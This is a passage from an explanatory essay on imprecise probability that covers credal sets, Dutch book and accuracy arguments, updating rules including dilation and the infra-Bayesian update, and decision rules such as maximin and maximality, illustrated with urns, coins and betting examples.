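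A credal set gives the same figure. Buying the first prize at 5,000 makes sense only if its expected value is at least 5,000, which is true when green is at least as probable as black. Buying the second prize at 4,000 adds another linear constraint. The credal set contains the distributions (green, red, black) that satisfy both constraints, and its corners are (0, 1, 0), (0.2, 0.8, 0), (5/9, 0, 4/9) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). The third prize's lowest expected value over this set is 2,800, at (0.2, 0.8, 0).

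This agreement is an instance of a general theorem. A set of buying prices is coherent if and only if each price is the lowest expected value of its bet over the distributions that satisfy

E_P(f) ≥ L(f) for every priced bet f.

If an agent has a price for every bet, her coherent lower expectations correspond one to one with closed, convex sets of distributions. The lowest expected value of each bet over such a set is a coherent price, and the set contains exactly the distributions that give every bet an expected value at least as high as its price. In the triangle, each bet and its price define a straight line and exclude the distributions on one side of it. Together, these exclusions leave only the original set, because a line can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it.

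When the agent prices every bet, coherence reduces to three conditions:

- L(f) is at least the smallest amount f can pay.
- L(λf) = λL(f) for any λ > 0.
- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

A single distribution satisfies the last condition with equality. Ellsberg's subject satisfies it with strict inequality, valuing two bets at $40 each but the pair at $100, which is $20 more than their sum.

Coherence is a weak requirement, as Walley accepted. Someone who gives every uncertain event a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 is coherent, but will never buy a bet for more than the least it can pay. The betting interpretation also has a practical weakness, because the prices an agent quotes may not reflect its credal set. A gap between its buying and selling prices may instead come from a desire for profit, or from suspicion that its opponent is better informed.

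### Why event probabilities are not enough

The probabilities of events determine the expected value of every bet for an exact distribution, but lower and upper probabilities don't do this for a credal set. Consider the line segment from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The probability of the first outcome ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, and the probabilities of the other two each range from 0.2 to 0.4. Many distributions off the segment also respect these bounds, including (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) refers to the full set of distributions compatible with bounds on events by its standard name, the core.

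A bet that pays 1 on the second outcome and −1 on the third has an expected value of exactly 0 under every distribution on the segment, because each gives the two outcomes equal probability. In the core, the bet's expected value ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. Someone whose credal set is the segment would take the bet if paid any amount, however small, while someone whose set is the core would have to be paid at least 0.2.

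The forecaster's judgement about rain and snow left her event bounds unchanged, but it raises the lower expectation from 0.1 to 0.15 for a bet that pays 1 on rain and −1 on snow. The event bounds lose this information, which Miranda gives as the reason the theory starts from prices for bets and treats the probabilities of events as a special case.

### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that degrees of belief must be exact probabilities. In his argument, an agent states one price for each bet and will both buy and sell at that price. According to the standard Dutch book theorem, these prices avoid sure loss if and only if they are expected values under a single probability distribution.

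Prices must be additive to rule out a sure loss. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 in dry weather for $0.30, one that pays $1 in rain for $0.30, and one that pays $1 in either for $0.80. An opponent can sell it the combined ticket and buy the two separate ones. The payoffs cancel, so the agent loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If the combined ticket were cheaper than the other two together, the opponent would reverse the trades, so the agent avoids a sure loss from these trades only if it prices the combined ticket at $0.60, the sum of the other two prices.

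These three prices are the forecaster's own lower probabilities, but the trick doesn't work on her because they are only buying prices. She won't sell the dry-weather ticket for less than $0.70 or the rain ticket for less than $0.50, so her opponent would have to pay $1.20 for the tickets he needs. Miranda gives a clearer example, with five outcomes and four bets that all have a price of 0. The agent's prices are coherent if it treats 0 only as a buying price or only as a selling price. If it treats 0 as both, an opponent can sell it two of the bets and buy the other two from it, and the agent loses 1 whatever happens.

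The argument for exact probabilities therefore depends on the requirement that anyone unwilling to buy at a price must be happy to sell at it. Cedric Smith questioned this requirement in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that without it, the theorem has weaker premises and implies only that rational prices come from a set of distributions. That set may have only one member, but it doesn't have to.

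A Bayesian can reply that life sometimes forces us to take one side or the other. An agent that judges forced trades separately by their worst cases can indeed lose money for certain. Suppose the forecaster keeps her judgement that rain is at least twice as probable as snow, and must either buy or sell each of the following:

- A ticket that pays $100 on rain, at $40.50. Her worst expected result is −$10.50 if she buys and −$9.50 if she sells, so she sells.
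- A ticket that pays $100 on snow, at $9.50. Her worst expected result is −$9.50 if she buys and −$10.50 if she sells, so she buys.
- A bet that pays $100 on rain and costs her another $100 on snow, at $32. Her worst expected result is −$17 if she buys and −$18 if she sells, so she buys.

The payoffs cancel and she is $1 poorer. If she had considered the three trades together, she would have taken the opposite side of each and made $1 for certain. So even when trades are compulsory, the Dutch book works only against an agent that considers them one at a time. Adam Elga describes a similar difficulty for optional trades, in which an imprecise agent may decline both bets in a pair that together guarantee a gain.

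The same qualification applies to the claim in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) that the odds of an agent with a credal set are coherent at any one time, whatever decision rule it uses. The paper contrasts this with Alpha Cut, a recent rule for updating credal sets. After three heads and one tail, the paper's Alpha Cut agent gives heads a lower probability of 0.736 when it considers betting on heads, and tails a lower probability of 0.721 when it considers betting on tails. These add up to more than 1, so no probability distribution satisfies both. The agent buys two tickets at $0.60 each, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $1 on tails, and loses $0.20 whichever side comes up.

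But an agent that updates in the ordinary way can fall into the same trap. The players in the paper value a bet by giving a weight of 3/4 to its highest expected payoff and 1/4 to its lowest. In this example, ordinary updating gives heads a probability between 0.038 and 0.981, so the rule values each ticket at more than $0.72, and an agent that considered the tickets separately would buy both. The problem comes from this rule rather than the credal set, since an agent that paid no more than its lower expectations would buy neither ticket.

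### The accuracy argument

Some philosophers think that a risk of losing money is the wrong kind of reason for a belief. They argue instead that beliefs should be accurate, and measure accuracy with a scoring rule, which penalises a stated probability according to what happens. Under the Brier score, someone who states probability x receives a penalty of (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. If her actual probability is p, her expected penalty is

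p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

This is lowest only at x = p, so the rule is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster expects her best score when she states her real probability.

De Finetti showed that beliefs that break the laws of probability are needlessly inaccurate. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6. Whether or not it rains, her total squared-error penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, but it would have been 0.5 if she had given each a probability of 0.5. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, give conditions under which other strictly proper rules lead to the same standard of coherence as betting does. According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), the later general theorems still assumed a continuous scoring rule.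 The paper looks for the weakest assumption that would suffice.

None of this counts against credal sets yet, because it assumes that a belief in an event is a single number. To compare exact and imprecise beliefs, we need a way to score an interval. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule for intervals is strictly proper. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, generalise the result and direct it at the philosopher Jim Joyce, who defends both imprecise beliefs and the accuracy argument. They show that six assumptions are inconsistent:

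- **Imprecision:** a belief about an event can be any closed interval of probabilities, including one of zero width.
- **Extensionality:** the penalty depends only on the belief and on whether the event happens.
- **Quantifiability:** the penalty is a nonnegative number.
- **Continuity:** similar intervals receive similar penalties.
- **Admissibility:** anyone who considers a belief rational must also consider rational any belief that is at least as accurate whatever happens.
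- **Strict immodesty:** a rational person considers only her own belief rational.

"Rational" here means rational on grounds of accuracy alone.

Suppose two different intervals had the same penalty if the event happened. One of them would then be at least as accurate as the other whether or not the event happened, because only their penalties if it didn't happen could differ. Anyone who held the other belief would have to consider this one rational too, which strict immodesty forbids. So no two intervals can have the same penalty if the event happens. But suppose we start with the interval [0.2, 0.6], raise the lower end to 0.4, raise the upper end to 0.8, return the lower end to 0.2 and return the upper end to 0.6. The penalty changes continuously and finishes where it began, so two different intervals along the way must have the same penalty, which we have just ruled out. Exact probabilities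 avoid the problem because a single number can return to its starting value only by passing through the same values again.

Giving up continuity is unattractive because the penalty would then have to be discontinuous in every region of the space of intervals, as Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove. Joyce gives up quantifiability instead. He suggests that an indeterminate belief may also have indeterminate accuracy, so under the Brier score the belief [1/3, 2/3] in a true proposition would have every penalty from 1/9 to 4/9. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler answer that even someone with exact beliefs can be accurate about Seattle's climate and inaccurate about German geography. In their view, how to combine the two into one number depends on what she cares about, so Joyce's reasoning would also count against measuring the accuracy of exact beliefs with a single number.

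They would give up strict immodesty. They argue that a person should not consider her own belief irrational, but she needn't think that everyone who disagrees with her by 0.001 is irrational. This avoids the inconsistency, but they prove that, under some modest conditions, the penalty for an interval must always equal the penalty for some exact number inside it. One of these conditions is that moving every probability in a belief closer to the truth must reduce the penalty. One measure that meets the conditions scores an interval by its midpoint, so complete ignorance, [0, 1], counts as exactly as accurate as a confident 1/2 for a coin that someone has tossed many times.

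The theorem draws on work by the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, who argues that accuracy alone is never a reason to adopt an imprecise belief instead of an exact one. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler explain that her version assumes more about what rationality requires and less about how to measure accuracy.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who thinks both that only accuracy matters in a belief and that scarce evidence can require imprecision. They do not show that beliefs must be exact, because if an interval has the same penalty as an exact number whatever happens, accuracy gives us no reason to prefer the exact number. Most arguments for imprecision appeal to the quality of the evidence, which is separate from accuracy. In Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's example, a historian knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, while someone else believes it because he thinks every nineteenth-century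 president did. Their beliefs are equally accurate, but the historian's has better grounds.

The impossibility result is a more practical problem for anyone who wants to collect imprecise forecasts, since a score based on the midpoint gives forecasters no incentive to report how wide their interval is. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) finds, as Fröhlich and Williamson did in 2024, that proper scoring and calibration go together for exact forecasts but not always for imprecise ones. Calibration means, for instance, that events given a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier* (2026) describes the scoring proposal closest to its own approach as still mainly theoretical, without a fully operational procedure for finding the right score.

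### Exact and imprecise players in a betting game

A Bayesian might instead ask which agent earns more. Peden and colleagues simulated a game in which players see four tosses of a coin and can then bet on the next. A ticket that pays $1 on heads is offered at a random price, and each player can buy it, take the opposite side or abstain. Each test had 1,000 games with the same coin, whose probability of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and players remembered all the tosses from earlier games.

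The exact player, Stan, starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias. After h heads in n tosses, his probability for heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The imprecise player's credal set gives heads a probability between (h + 1)/(n + 100) and (h + 99)/(n + 100). It uses the rule with weights of 3/4 and 1/4, which did best among the imprecise rules in earlier tests. The imprecise player earned less than Stan on strongly biased coins and matched him on the rest. Suppose a coin with bias 0.9 has landed heads eight times out of nine, and a ticket costs $0.70. Stan's probability is 0.82, so he buys. The imprecise player's interval is from 0.08 to 0.98, and it takes the opposite side.

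Much of this loss comes from slow learning. An exact player could start with a prior in the middle of the same credal set, equivalent to having already seen 50 heads and 50 tails. After the nine tosses, this player's probability for heads would be only 0.53, and the player would make the same mistake. Peden and colleagues accept that a credal set with faster-learning members would do better. If the interval ran from (h + 1)/(n + 3) to (h + 2)/(n + 3), it would be 0.75 to 0.83 after the nine tosses, and the player would buy the ticket under any sensible rule. But that player would start out certain that the probability of heads was between 1/3 and 2/3, which is a poor way to express ignorance. Peden and colleagues call this trade-off between learning quickly and expressing ignorance the Ambiguity Dilemma.

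The game favors Stan in other ways too. A maximin player would have abstained at $0.70, because both sides of the bet have negative lower expectations. When players are scored by average profit, abstaining counts as a missed opportunity, and the protection it gives against losses adds nothing to the score. The players also know that each coin has a fixed bias and that its tosses are independent, so the problem is realizable and a player who starts with a uniform prior soon learns the bias.

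## Learning from evidence with a credal set

The imprecise player in the betting game learned from each toss by applying Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in its credal set. This is the usual way to update a credal set. Suppose the weather forecaster, who puts rain between 0.3 and 0.5 and snow at no more than 0.2, learns that tomorrow won't be dry. Conditioning the corners of her set gives these results:

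| Corner (dry, rain, snow) | Probability of rain, if not dry |
|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.71 |

Her probability of rain now lies between 0.6 and 1. Checking the corners is enough because conditioning a mixture of distributions gives a mixture of the conditioned distributions, with different weights. Dividing the lower probability of rain by the lower probability of a wet day would give the wrong lower bound. Both are 0.3, so the result would be 1 instead of 0.6.

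Miranda explains how to get the same number from betting prices. Consider a ticket that pays $1 on rain, with a refund if the day is dry. At a price of x, the buyer gains 1 − x in rain and loses x in snow. The worst corner for her is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), where the expected gain is 0.3(1 − x) − 0.2x, which is zero at x = 0.6. In general, the lower expectation of f given E is the x that solves

L(1_E (f − x)) = 0,

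where 1_E equals 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. This is the Generalised Bayes Rule, and it agrees with conditioning every distribution as long as they all give E a positive probability. To make it a rule for learning, Walley added an "updating principle": the price someone would pay now for the refundable ticket is also the price she would pay for an ordinary one after learning that E is true.

Bayes' rule is undefined for a distribution that gave the evidence probability zero. Suppose a coin's tosses are independent, its probability of heads is somewhere in [0, 1/4], and it lands heads. The set includes a distribution that gave heads probability zero, and coherence alone allows that distribution to be updated to any belief about the next toss. The most cautious update therefore widens the interval from [0, 1/4] to [0, 1], which seems perverse. The more common response, which the Stanford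 Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes in its definition of updating, is to discard such distributions and condition the rest. The interval becomes (0, 1/4], and closing it by adding 0 brings back a distribution under which the coin never lands heads again. All the remaining distributions count equally, whether they gave the evidence a probability of 0.9 or one in a million.

### Dilation

Evidence can also make every bound on an event wider, which is called dilation. Suppose a coin is fair and its toss is independent of an event A, about which the agent knows nothing at all. Let x be the probability of A, which may be anything from 0 to 1. The agent then learns that the coin landed heads if and only if A is true. The probability of heads and A was x/2, and the probability of tails and not A was (1 − x)/2, so the evidence had probability 1/2 whatever x is. By Bayes' rule, the new probability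 of heads is

(x/2) / (1/2) = x.

The agent's probability for heads has gone from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval [0, 1]. If it had instead learned that exactly one of heads and A is true, its new probability for heads would have been 1 − x, and the interval would again have been [0, 1].

The philosopher Roger White turned this into a puzzle in 2010. Someone who knows whether A is true writes "A" on one side of a fair coin and "not A" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it, and it lands with "A" showing. White finds it absurd that this should change your belief that heads has probability 1/2, since you have no idea whether A is true.

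Dilation doesn't require total ignorance. In one of Miranda's examples, the first urn holds a red ball and a green ball. If you draw green, you draw next from a second urn, and if you draw red, you draw next from a third. The second and third urns each hold two green balls, one red ball and two balls of unknown colour. If the second ball is green, the probability that the first was green widens from 1/2 to the interval from 1/3 to 2/3. If the second ball is red, the interval is 1/4 to 3/4. The result seems less odd here, because the second ball would be evidence about the first if you knew how the two urns differed.

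Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman showed in 1993 that dilation always involves this kind of uncertainty about which way the evidence points. Suppose evidence E lowers the lower probability of H and raises its upper probability. Under the distribution with the lowest probability of H given E, H must have been more probable before E, so E is evidence against H. Likewise, E is evidence for H under the distribution with the highest probability of H given E. As we move from the first distribution to the second by mixing them, the dependence between E and H changes continuously from negative to positive, so E and H are independent under some mixture. A convex set can therefore dilate only if it contains such a distribution, with negative dependence on one side of it and positive dependence on the other.

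This answers White's claim that the evidence is irrelevant, because seeing "A" is irrelevant to heads only if A has probability exactly 1/2, and the agent hasn't accepted that. White also appeals to the Reflection Principle, on which an agent's present belief should match what it expects to believe later. The agent knows that its interval for heads will be [0, 1] whichever side shows, so he argues that the interval should already be [0, 1].

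Jim Joyce and others reply that the interval for heads is only part of the agent's belief. Each distribution in the set satisfies the principle, since the average of x and 1 − x is 1/2. The two possible updated sets also differ, even though they give heads the same interval. For example, they give different values to a pair of tickets, one paying $1 on heads and the other paying $1 if A is false. If "A" shows, exactly one ticket wins, so the pair is worth $1. If "not A" shows, both win or both lose, and the pair's expected value could be anything from $0 to $2.

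This reply explains how the belief changes, but it doesn't remove the practical problem. Suppose a maximin agent, which picks the option with the highest lower expectation, can keep $0.40 or swap it for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Before looking at the painted coin, it values the ticket at $0.50 and swaps. After looking, it values the ticket at $0 and keeps the money, whichever side shows. It would therefore pay up to $0.10 to avoid free information. Good proved in 1967 that an exact Bayesian never has a reason to pay to avoid free information.

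The width of an interval can't be a general measure of how little evidence someone has, because in dilation the interval widens as evidence comes in.

### Belief inertia

Sometimes evidence doesn't change the interval. If the prior probability that the earlier urn is red-heavy rather than black-heavy can be anything from 0 to 1, the interval is still [0, 1] after a hundred red balls. Each red ball triples the odds of red-heavy, but every final probability can be reached from some prior in the set. Removing the dogmatic priors, 0 and 1, doesn't help, because priors arbitrarily close to them remain. A prior interval of [0.1, 0.9] does allow learning, and five red balls in a row move it to roughly [0.96, 0.9995].

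The same happens with a coin if the set contains every prior over its bias. Some of these priors assign nearly all their probability to a bias of 0.01, and others to a bias of 0.99, and no finite number of tosses brings all the resulting posteriors close together. Walley accepted this as the natural result of starting from complete ignorance, but he thought that priors close to complete ignorance could still lead to reasonable conclusions.

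His remedy is to limit how stubborn the priors can be. Each prior in his set starts with a guess t for the probability of heads and gives that guess the weight of s imaginary tosses. After k heads in n real tosses, its probability of heads is (k + st)/(n + s). Letting t range from 0 to 1 gives the bounds

k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s).

With s = 2 and 7 heads in 10 tosses, the lower and upper probabilities of heads are 7/12 and 9/12 (about 0.58 and 0.75). The interval was [0, 1] before the first toss, and its width shrinks to s/(n + s) after n tosses. The slow learner in the betting game had a similar set, but its priors carried the weight of 100 imaginary tosses.

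The evidence doesn't determine s. After the same 10 tosses, the interval is 0.64 to 0.73 if s = 1 and 0.35 to 0.85 if s = 10. An agent that pays no more than its lower expectation would buy a $1 ticket on heads for $0.60 if s = 1, but not if s = 2. Choosing s also gives up some of the ignorance the set was supposed to represent. Under these priors, the probability that the first two tosses differ is 2t(1 − t)s/(s + 1), which is at most 1/3 when s = 2. So an agent that uses s = 2 and claims to know nothing about the first toss must still assign a probability of at least 2/3 to the first two tosses matching, compared with 1/2 for a fair coin.

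Another approach is to discard priors that gave the evidence low probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, study the extreme version, a maximum-likelihood rule that keeps only the priors that gave the evidence the highest probability. If the set contains every prior over the coin's bias, 7 heads in 10 tosses leave only the prior that puts all its probability on a bias of 0.7. A single head would leave only the prior that puts all its probability on the coin always landing heads. A milder threshold would avoid such certainty after so little evidence, but someone has to choose it, as with s. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, proposes keeping the conditional beliefs that the agent holds with most confidence. His framework includes both the maximum-likelihood rule and conditioning every prior as special cases.

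### When evidence reverses a preference

Even without dilation or inertia, conditioning every distribution can make a maximin agent abandon its own plans. Suppose Ellsberg's single urn has black marbles in place of blue, so that 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Let q be the probability of black, which lies between 0 and 2/3. As before, the agent prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", each of which pays 1 if it wins. The first wins with probability 2/3, and the second with probability 1 − q, which is 1/3 in the worst case. Someone then draws a marble and reports that it isn't yellow, so the first bet now wins only on black and the second only on red. Conditioning gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + q), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and black a probability from 0 to 2/3. The worst case is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent wants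 to switch to the second bet.

Both bets win if the marble is yellow, so an agent that starts with "black or yellow" and switches bets only if it hears "not yellow" gets the same payoffs as if it had chosen "red or yellow", the bet it rejected at the start. This reversal is called dynamic inconsistency. The agent would pay a fee to switch after hearing "not yellow", but before the draw it would pay to prevent itself from switching.

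The reversal doesn't depend on an extreme credal set. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) gives an example in which one colour has a known probability of 1/3 and each of the others has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. After the agent learns "not yellow", the worst-case probability is 4/9 for the known colour and 3/7 for the unknown colour, so the agent still reverses its preference.

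Hanany and Klibanoff explain why a better conditioning rule cannot solve this by itself. Ellsberg's subjects typically prefer red to black when yellow pays nothing, and black to red when yellow pays 1. Once they learn the ball is not yellow, the choice between red and black is the same in both cases. An agent that considers only what can still happen must therefore choose the same colour both times, which contradicts one of its earlier preferences.

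If the agent conditions every prior on the evidence, it chooses red, which is wrong when yellow pays. The maximum-likelihood rule leads to the opposite mistake. The evidence "not yellow" is most probable if there are no yellow marbles, so this rule gives black a probability of 2/3 and red 1/3. The agent then chooses black, which contradicts its plan for the case where yellow doesn't pay.

This leaves three options: give up Ellsberg's preferences, accept that plans and later choices will sometimes conflict, or let the payoff on yellow affect the choice after yellow has been ruled out. In *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Pires derives the rule that every prior should be conditioned. Her axioms exclude the third option because they require preferences after learning E to ignore what the agent would have received if E were false. Hanany and Klibanoff take the third option and condition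 only some of the priors, selected according to the choice the agent faces. For the urn above, when yellow pays, keeping only the priors under which black is at least as probable as red would be enough to avoid a conflict between plan and choice.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Kosoy and Appel also take the third option, but they keep every distribution and attach an extra number to each. Their basic object is an affine measure, which is a pair (m, b). The measure m assigns a nonnegative number to each outcome, like a probability distribution, but these numbers needn't add up to 1. The offset b is a nonnegative number that the agent counts as already secured. The value of a payoff f, which must lie between 0 and 1, is

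Σ m(x) f(x) + b, summed over all outcomes x.

An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of affine measures, and its lower expectation L(f) is the lowest value that any of them gives f. L must be 0 for a constant payoff of 0 and 1 for a constant payoff of 1. A credal set is the special case in which every measure adds up to 1 and every offset is 0. The full definition also adds to the set every affine measure that can't change any lower expectation, so that two sets leading to the same choices count as the same infradistribution.

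Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the update in a form simple enough to program, and they wrote a program that uses it. Let g be the payoff the agent would have received in the cases that the evidence E rules out. The update has two steps:

1. For each affine measure, delete the part of m outside E and add Σ m(x) g(x), summed over the deleted outcomes, to the offset.
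2. Renormalise the whole set. Subtract L(0) from every offset, then divide every measure and offset by L(1) − L(0), using the lower expectations from after step 1.

On Ellsberg's urn, the set starts with measures (1/3, q, 2/3 − q) for red, black and yellow, all with an offset of 0. Suppose yellow pays 1 under either bet. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, each measure becomes (1/3, q) for red and black, with an offset of 2/3 − q. The bet on black is worth q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3 for every q. The bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q, which is 1/3 in the worst case. These worst-case values are the same as before the observation, so the agent still prefers black.

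Renormalising changes nothing in this case, because L(0) is 0 and L(1) is 1. If yellow pays nothing, all the offsets stay at 0 and L(1) is 1/3, so the agent multiplies everything by 3. If yellow pays 1 and the agent knows that at least ten marbles are yellow, every offset is at least 1/9. The agent then subtracts 1/9 from each one and divides everything by 8/9.

| Case | Red, before renormalising | Black, before renormalising | Red, after | Black, after |
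|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow pays 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Yellow pays 1, at least ten yellow | 4/9 | 2/3 | 3/8 | 5/8 |

Renormalising never changes the ranking, because it shifts and scales every option by the same amounts. It fails only if L(1) = L(0), meaning that the agent's choices make no difference in the worst case. For example, if the evidence is "black" and the other colours yield nothing, the worst case is an urn with no black marbles. This failure corresponds to conditioning an exact distribution on an event of probability zero.

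Ordinary conditioning applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, dividing it by the probability it gave the evidence, so even a distribution that predicted the evidence badly regains full weight. The infra-Bayesian update divides the whole set by one number, so each measure's weight still reflects how well it predicted the evidence. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset adds the same constant to every option's value. Subtracting that constant and dividing by the probability of the evidence gives Bayes' rule. A maximin agent with a credal set therefore has to consider the branches that didn't happen, which an exact Bayesian can ignore.

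The drawback is that the agent's updated state no longer describes only the urn. With the same marbles and the same report, the agent acts as if black had probability 2/3 when yellow would have paid, and as if black were impossible when yellow would not have. In the second case, it would turn down a certain $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 on red, although two thirds of the remaining marbles might be black. Judged before the report, this choice does maximise the worst-case expected payoff. A plan that yields $0.90 on "not yellow" and nothing on yellow has an expected payoff of only $0.30 if all 60 unknown marbles are yellow, while the ticket on red is worth $0.33. Even so, someone who has just heard that the marble isn't yellow could reasonably ask why the possibility of yellow should still count.

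The payoff g also depends on what the agent would have done in the other branches. In the painted coin example, suppose the agent would have swapped its $0.40 for the ticket if "not A" had shown. When "A" shows, the offset is (1 − x)/2, and the ticket is worth x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 0.50 for every x. Keeping the money is worth only 0.20 in the worst case, so the agent swaps and no longer has a reason to avoid looking. But if it would have kept the money when "not A" showed, by the same calculation it should keep the money now. The update preserves whatever plan the agent already had, so the agent has to find the best complete plan before updating.

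Planning ahead can also overcome inertia. Suppose an agent whose credal set contains every prior over a coin's bias will see ten tosses, and can then buy a $1 ticket on heads or on tails for $0.49. If it conditions every prior on the tosses, it never buys, because its interval for the probability of heads is still [0, 1]. But the plan "buy whichever side came up more often, and nothing after a tie" has a positive expected profit for every bias. The profit is lowest for a fair coin, at about three quarters of a cent, compared with zero for never buying. An agent that adopts this plan and uses the infra-Bayesian update will carry it out.

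An agent that can choose a complete plan at the start and is sure to follow it will act the same way with or without the update. The update matters for an agent that must decide again at each step. Whether it is the right rule depends on whether the agent's original guarantee is still worth keeping after the agent has seen the evidence.

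## Choosing an action with a credal set

Most of the agents described so far use maximin, but an agent with a credal set can use other rules. Each option has a range of expected values, and when the ranges overlap it isn't obvious which option is best.

Suppose an event has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and an agent can choose one of three options:

- Option f pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.
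- Option g pays 1 if the event doesn't happen and 0 if it does.
- Option h pays 0.4 for certain.

### Rules that rank the options

Maximin compares lower expectations, which are 0.3 for f and g and 0.4 for h, so it picks h. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) describes maximin as the best an agent can do in a game against nature, where nature picks the distribution that minimises the agent's expected gain. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its best-known axioms. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a version in 1982 that ignores distributions the agent considers too unreliable.

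The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the Hurwicz rule in 1951. It gives a weight β to an option's upper expectation and 1 − β to its lower expectation. Under this rule, f and g each score 0.3 + 0.4β, so they rank above h whenever β is above 1/4. The imprecise player in the betting game used the rule with β = 3/4. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz cared less about this formula than about the class of rules that depend only on the best and worst cases. The weights could, for instance, change with the gap between the two cases. *Epistemic Risk and Picking Priors I* (2022) defends a generalised Hurwicz rule as a way to choose a prior.

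Minimax regret, which goes back to Savage, picks the option whose largest regret across the credal set is smallest. An option's regret under a given distribution is the amount by which its expected value falls short of the best available option's. The regret of f is largest when the event has probability 0.3, because f is then worth 0.3 and g is worth 0.7, a difference of 0.4. By symmetry, g's largest regret is also 0.4. The largest regret for h is only 0.3, so the rule picks h.

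An action's regret depends on which other actions are available. If g is removed, the largest regret for f falls to 0.1, because the best alternative is now h. The largest regret for h is still 0.3, so an agent following this rule picks f. Adding g back would make the agent switch from f to h, even though it wouldn't choose g.

### Rules that only eliminate options

Other rules leave the agent with a shortlist. E-admissibility, which I. J. Good and Isaac Levi defended, keeps an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Option f is best when the event's probability is at least 0.5, and g is best when it is at most 0.5. Under every distribution, f or g has an expected value of at least 0.5, so h is never best and the rule excludes it. Levi then applied further tests that depend on the agent's values.

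Maximality, Walley's rule, rejects an option d only if some single alternative e is better under every distribution, meaning that L(e − d) > 0. It keeps h because f is worse than h when the probability is below 0.4 and g is worse than h when it is above 0.6. It also keeps f and g.

Interval dominance rejects an option only if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. It also keeps all three options here, but in general it eliminates fewer options than maximality. In one of Troffaes's examples, a coin has a probability of heads between 0.28 and 0.7. A ticket that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails always has a higher expected value than one that pays 4.1 on heads and costs 0.3 on tails. Maximality therefore rejects the second ticket, but interval dominance keeps it because the two ranges of expected values overlap.

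Interval dominance is useful mostly because it takes less computation than maximality. Finding the upper and lower expectations of 100 options takes 200 linear programs, while comparing every pair for maximality takes 9,900. Interval dominance never removes a maximal option, so software can apply it first and then test only the remaining options for maximality.

Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option and every maximin choice is maximal. But a maximin choice needn't be E-admissible, and h is an example. Troffaes also points out that more precise beliefs can only shorten the shortlists. But they can make maximin choose an option it had previously rejected. If the agent learns that the event's probability is at least 0.45, the lower expectation of f rises to 0.45 and maximin switches to f.

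A shortlist also lets an agent have no preference between two options without considering them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a small improvement to one option breaks a tie but needn't settle a choice between options the agent can't compare. Under maximin, f and g were tied, so adding 0.01 to every payoff of f makes the agent prefer f. Under maximality, the improved f still doesn't eliminate g.

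### Tossing a coin

Now suppose the agent can toss a fair coin and take f on heads and g on tails. If the event has probability p, the expected payoff is

½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. This changes what most of the rules recommend:

| Rule | Choosing from f, g and h | With the coin toss as a fourth option |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | h | coin toss |
| Minimax regret | h | coin toss |
| Hurwicz, β = 3/4 | f or g | f or g |
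| E-admissibility | f, g | f, g, coin toss |
| Maximality | f, g, h | f, g, coin toss |
| Interval dominance | f, g, h | f, g, coin toss |

Maximality now rejects h because the coin toss beats it by 0.1 under every distribution. Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when an agent can randomise freely among its options. He counts this in favour of E-admissibility, which never keeps an option that a random mix of the others would beat.

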